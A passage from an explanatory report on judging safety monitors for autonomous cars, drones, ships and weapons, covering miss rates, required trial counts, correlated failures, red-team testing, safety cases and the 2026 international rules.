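| Catches 80% of problems | 20% | 4% | 40 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 138 |

By misses alone, the useless monitor is perfect and the best one looks poor.

Something similar happened in the runway-detection tests by Dario and colleagues. When they added moderate random noise to the images, the network got 60% of them wrong. The check on image statistics caught all of these errors, but only because it rejected every image, including the 40% the network got right. It also rejected every image for four of the other 14 kinds of degradation. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damage that is rare in practice, which is reasonable for an aircraft with another way to find the runway.

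Their results on ordinary images are less encouraging. The last column below follows from the other three.

| Checks in use | Errors caught, per 100 images | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Network features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
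| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the three checks caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on more than one in six of the accepted images. These figures slightly understate the first check's value, since an aircraft outside its operating limits shouldn't rely on the network even when its answer is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks leave too little of the system's output available for safety-critical use.

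### Counting accidents instead of errors

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures for evaluating a safety monitor in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. The first two add up to the hazard without a monitor. Engineers can calculate all three from the network's errors or from what happens to the vehicle, and the two methods can give very different results.

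Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while smoke, glare or another disturbance affected the camera. A monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. It caught about three quarters of the pedestrian detector's errors on individual images and wrongly rejected only 6.5% of images. Without the monitor, 15% of the drives would have ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents, but it also cut the time the car spent driving by 80%.

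The difference arises because a drive contains up to 220 images, and a single false alarm stopped the car permanently. A real car could set off again, so the 80% probably overstates the loss. But the monitor also failed to prevent half the accidents, which was not apparent from its good score on individual images.

False alarms can be dangerous for a drone that has to land in an emergency. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that examined possible landing zones more closely and rejected those that seemed to contain a road or building. It removed about 80% of the hazard when judged zone by zone, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would actually have come down. Rejecting a safe zone sometimes left no other, and the drone then had to stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it was. An assessor of the survey drone should therefore ask how much harm the monitor prevents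 over whole flights, with the fallback included.

### How many trials are enough

If the true miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below m at 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

This gives 299 trials for a miss rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The 95% describes the test. If the monitor really missed 1% of problems, it would get through 299 trials without a miss slightly less than 5% of the time. With one miss, the 1% claim requires 473 trials, and with two it requires 628.

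Each trial has to contain a real problem, because a normal flight can't show whether the monitor would miss one. If one flight in 1,000 involves a false position, collecting 299 such cases would take about 299,000 flights. Engineers therefore have to create most of the faults themselves, for example by feeding the drone's receiver a false signal in a shielded hall. They can use the same formula for false alarms, but with normal flights as the trials.

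These are minimum numbers, and a good monitor can easily fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, would complete 2,995 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) calculates that a component with that rate needs 19,439 trials, with some failures allowed, to have an 80% chance of passing at the same 5% significance level.

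Testing whole vehicles takes far longer still. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses a calculation by RAND, a US research organisation, that driverless cars would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers in 2013. Cars that only just met this target would have about 43 fatal events over that distance.

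### When trials aren't independent

Suppose engineers run 299 trials over 30 days, about ten a day, and the weather alone decides the result, so all trials on the same day turn out the same. They then have only 30 independent trials, enough to show a miss rate below about 10%, but not below 1%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures cluster. A vehicle can enter a region of difficult inputs and stay there, one failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and conditions can get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. They found that a record without failures can justify less confidence than a record with a few, because isolated failures are evidence that results vary from trial to trial, while an unbroken run of successes could also come from effectively repeating the same trial.

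They use conservative Bayesian inference, a method that combines trials with what the assessor had good reason to believe beforehand. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design target ε. The method then assumes the least favourable case that fits this statement. For a required limit b and n independent trials without a failure, that case puts the rate either exactly at ε or just above b, which gives:

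confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For a target of 0.1% and a limit of 1%, the number of trials needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before the trials | Trials without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high initial confidence could reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount. This holds only if separate evidence supports that confidence, such as a proof that part of the software is correct or a long record with a very similar system. Without such evidence, designers could skip hundreds of trials just because they are optimistic. Salako and Zhao also warn that when initial confidence is too low and the trials may be correlated, more successful trials can eventually reduce confidence.

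### Attacks and red teams

Even a large set of trials is unrepresentative when an attacker chooses which case the monitor will face. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to falsify the drone's position, and the monitor misses ten of them. Attacks chosen at random would succeed 1% of the time. But an attacker who buys the same model and tries 100 methods on it has about a 65% chance of finding one that works. If the attacker then uses that method on every flight, the monitor's miss rate against them is 100%, which the 299 successful trials do not measure.

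Red-team testing is a better way to look for such weaknesses. The operator pays skilled people to attack the system as an adversary would. For the drone, these testers should have a copy to practise on, know the alarm thresholds, and try both to avoid alarms and to provoke needless aborts. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and engineers can replay it after every software update. The testers can also report how much time, money and physical access they needed.

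A failed attack is much weaker evidence. If four people find nothing in three weeks, the result applies only to those people, their equipment and that amount of time. It doesn't give a probability of attack or a miss rate, and a new technique can succeed a month later.

Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many weaknesses have not yet been found. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four should be left. This estimate assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, but both teams find the easy ones first, so the true total is probably higher.

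Comparing results between products is difficult too. Sharifi and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for how well small drones resist jamming, and researchers use different jammers and measures. Some jammers adapt: they detect when a radio changes frequency and follow it. A drone that resisted a jammer that doesn't adapt in every trial might fail within seconds against one that does, so the assessor should ask whether the attacker in the tests could react to the defence.

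### What shared failures do to the numbers

Suppose the drone's main navigation fails once in 1,000 demands, and its monitor misses 1% of those failures. If the two are independent, an undetected failure occurs once in 100,000 demands. But some failures will also disable the monitor, for example a power fault that affects both computers. If f is the failure rate of the main function, m the monitor's miss rate when it is working, and c the share of failures that also disable it, the rate of undetected failures is:

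P = f × [c + (1 − c) × m]

With c at one tenth, this is 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.009), or about 1 in 9,000.

| Failures that also disable the monitor | Monitor misses 1% | Monitor misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |

In the last row, making the monitor ten times better improves the result by only 8%. Giving the monitor its own battery or sensor would be a better use of the money.

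The way engineers measure the miss rate can hide shared failures. If they play recorded navigation errors to a monitor on a healthy computer, they will measure a miss rate of 1%, because nothing in that test can disable the monitor. They need trials on the whole drone that cut its supply voltage, heat its processor or cover its camera. If a tenth of failures disable the monitor, 26 representative failures in such trials have a 95% chance of revealing at least one miss.

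It is tempting to assume that sensing systems fail independently, because this can greatly reduce the testing needed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims for no more than one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. Showing a one-in-a-billion rate directly takes on the order of a billion examples. But if two sensing systems are nearly independent, each can fail up to about once in 32,000 examples, and engineers can test each one separately with about 100,000 examples.

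The paper notes that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If there is fog 1% of the time, and both sensors fail together in one in 1,000 foggy examples, fog alone causes joint failures in one in 100,000 examples overall, which is 10,000 times the target rate. Testing each sensor separately in clear weather would not reveal these joint failures.

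*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies the influences that redundant parts share and calculates failure probabilities separately for each condition. In one of its examples, a car detects a steering failure and then uses its brakes to stop. An assessor would have to check whether the steering and brakes share a power supply, a data cable or a computer. The argument for independence should list all shared parts, designers, training data and suppliers, and give for each either a test or a reason to show that it can't cause both functions to fail.

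### Joining safety and security in one argument

A safety case brings all this together. It breaks a claim down into smaller claims, gives an argument for each, and attaches the evidence. For the survey drone, the main claim might be that it exposes bystanders to a risk below 1 in 100,000 per flight within its operating limits. The claims below it could include these:

| Claim | Evidence | What it depends on |
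|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects position errors caused by faults | Trials with created faults | The drone runs the software used in the trials |
| The drone runs that software | Signature checks and measured boot | Nobody else has the signing key |
| The drone can get home after a position alarm | Flights by camera over different ground | No snow, fog or darkness |
| An attacker who falsifies the position can't cause a crash into people | Red-team tests, and a separate gate that blocks dangerous commands | The gate has its own sensor and clock |

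The first two rows show why safety and security teams can't write their cases separately. The trials are worthless as evidence if an attacker can replace the software they tested. Security measures also need safety evidence, since a failed boot check must not stop the computer during flight. Similarly, *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) stresses that the interaction between a supervisor and the main system must not create new kinds of failure.

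Engineers can multiply failure rates for worn parts, but they have no comparable rate for a determined attacker, so they can't combine the two kinds of evidence into a single number. The security part of the argument should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and show that the damage would be limited, for example by a separate gate like the one in Borghoff and colleagues' simulations.

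### Updates and checks after deployment

An update can invalidate a safety case without introducing a bug. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the drone's landing network on more pictures, and it makes fewer mistakes. The monitor's thresholds came from the old network's internal features, so the monitor may miss the new network's errors or raise constant false alarms. Guerin and colleagues caution that results for a monitor apply only to one network in one set of conditions.

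After each change, engineers should mark every claim in the safety case that depends on the changed part and repeat the tests for those claims. A new map colour needs almost no work, while a new camera affects the navigation, the landing network and both of their monitors. Replaying recorded faults on a computer keeps the cost down, but some trials need a real flight. The case can also become outdated without any change to the drone, for instance if somebody publishes a way to extract its signing key or the operator starts flying in a region with more interference. Software that learns from each flight changes its own self-assessment, so the assessor needs a limit on how far that self-assessment may drift before new tests are required.

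Operators should decide in advance which results would make them withdraw a claim. Suppose they claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures. If that were true, three or more misses in the first 60 real failures would happen only about 2% of the time, so seeing that many would be a good reason to ground the fleet.

However, the operator first has to notice that the monitor missed an error. Lost drones may leave no data, and a drone with a slightly false position may return with nothing visibly wrong. After each flight, the operator could compare the recorded satellite positions with the landmarks in the survey images. This would reveal harmless errors that the monitor missed. Such errors are far more common than crashes, so they give much earlier warning.

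### Rules for driverless cars

The most detailed new rules are for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted identical requirements under two international agreements. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the first agreement accept one another's approvals, while the second, which includes the US, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the secretary of the responsible UN working party expected January 2027.

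GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what manufacturers must provide under the version for the second agreement: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. UN News (2026) adds that the safety management system needs an audit and must cover the whole life of the driving system. Cars must record safety-relevant data, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a duty to report critical occurrences. An assessor could use those records to count misses in service.

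Under a June 2026 amendment proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would describe how the system responds to failures, whether by fallback operation, redundancy, diverse components or switching off functions, and would document the limits of each simulation tool.

The rules require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relies on the safety case rather than a fixed performance figure. This is sensible because showing this by road tests alone would take billions of miles. It also means the quality of the result depends on assessors who can recognise a weak argument for independence.

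Some countries will add their own requirements. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more technical detail, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has a consolidated version dated 24 March 2026.

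Three industry standards give manufacturers more guidance on the evidence. UL 4600, first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover but sets no numerical pass mark. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part has failed, as when Cruise's software misjudged a collision. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles.

### Rules for ships, drones and weapons

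The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that the code is voluntary, applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The IMO's MASS Code sets goals instead of detailed technical rules, and its overall goal is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, explains that the code covers four degrees of autonomy, from crewed ships with automated decision support to ships that determine their own actions. The master stays responsible for the ship at all times, even from ashore, as Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) also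 reports. A master ashore can't exercise that responsibility when the link to the ship fails, so a shipowner still has to show that the ship can recognise its own limits and carry out a fallback alone.

The EU's 2019 product rules for small drones (Delegated Regulation 2019/945) require several classes to have a predictable way to regain a lost data link or end the flight with less risk to others. These rules cover the loss of contact but not a false position. The European regulator EASA published guidance on machine learning in aviation in 2024, but it covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, not a drone that has no person to consult.

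Rules also depend on the drone's integrity. Manufacturers usually load restrictions such as no-fly zones around airports before sale, but Rout and Kumar found few ways to enforce a temporary restriction on a drone that an attacker has compromised.

The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 comes close to requiring self-assessment in autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive also calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and for new tests after changes to the system.

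When a weapon without a communication link reaches a limit, it can only break off, and it will do so only if its software detects the limit. If someone falsifies its position, the weapon could be outside its permitted area while the software calculates that it is still inside. Tests of this requirement therefore have to include spoofing, and the weapon needs a second way to determine its position.
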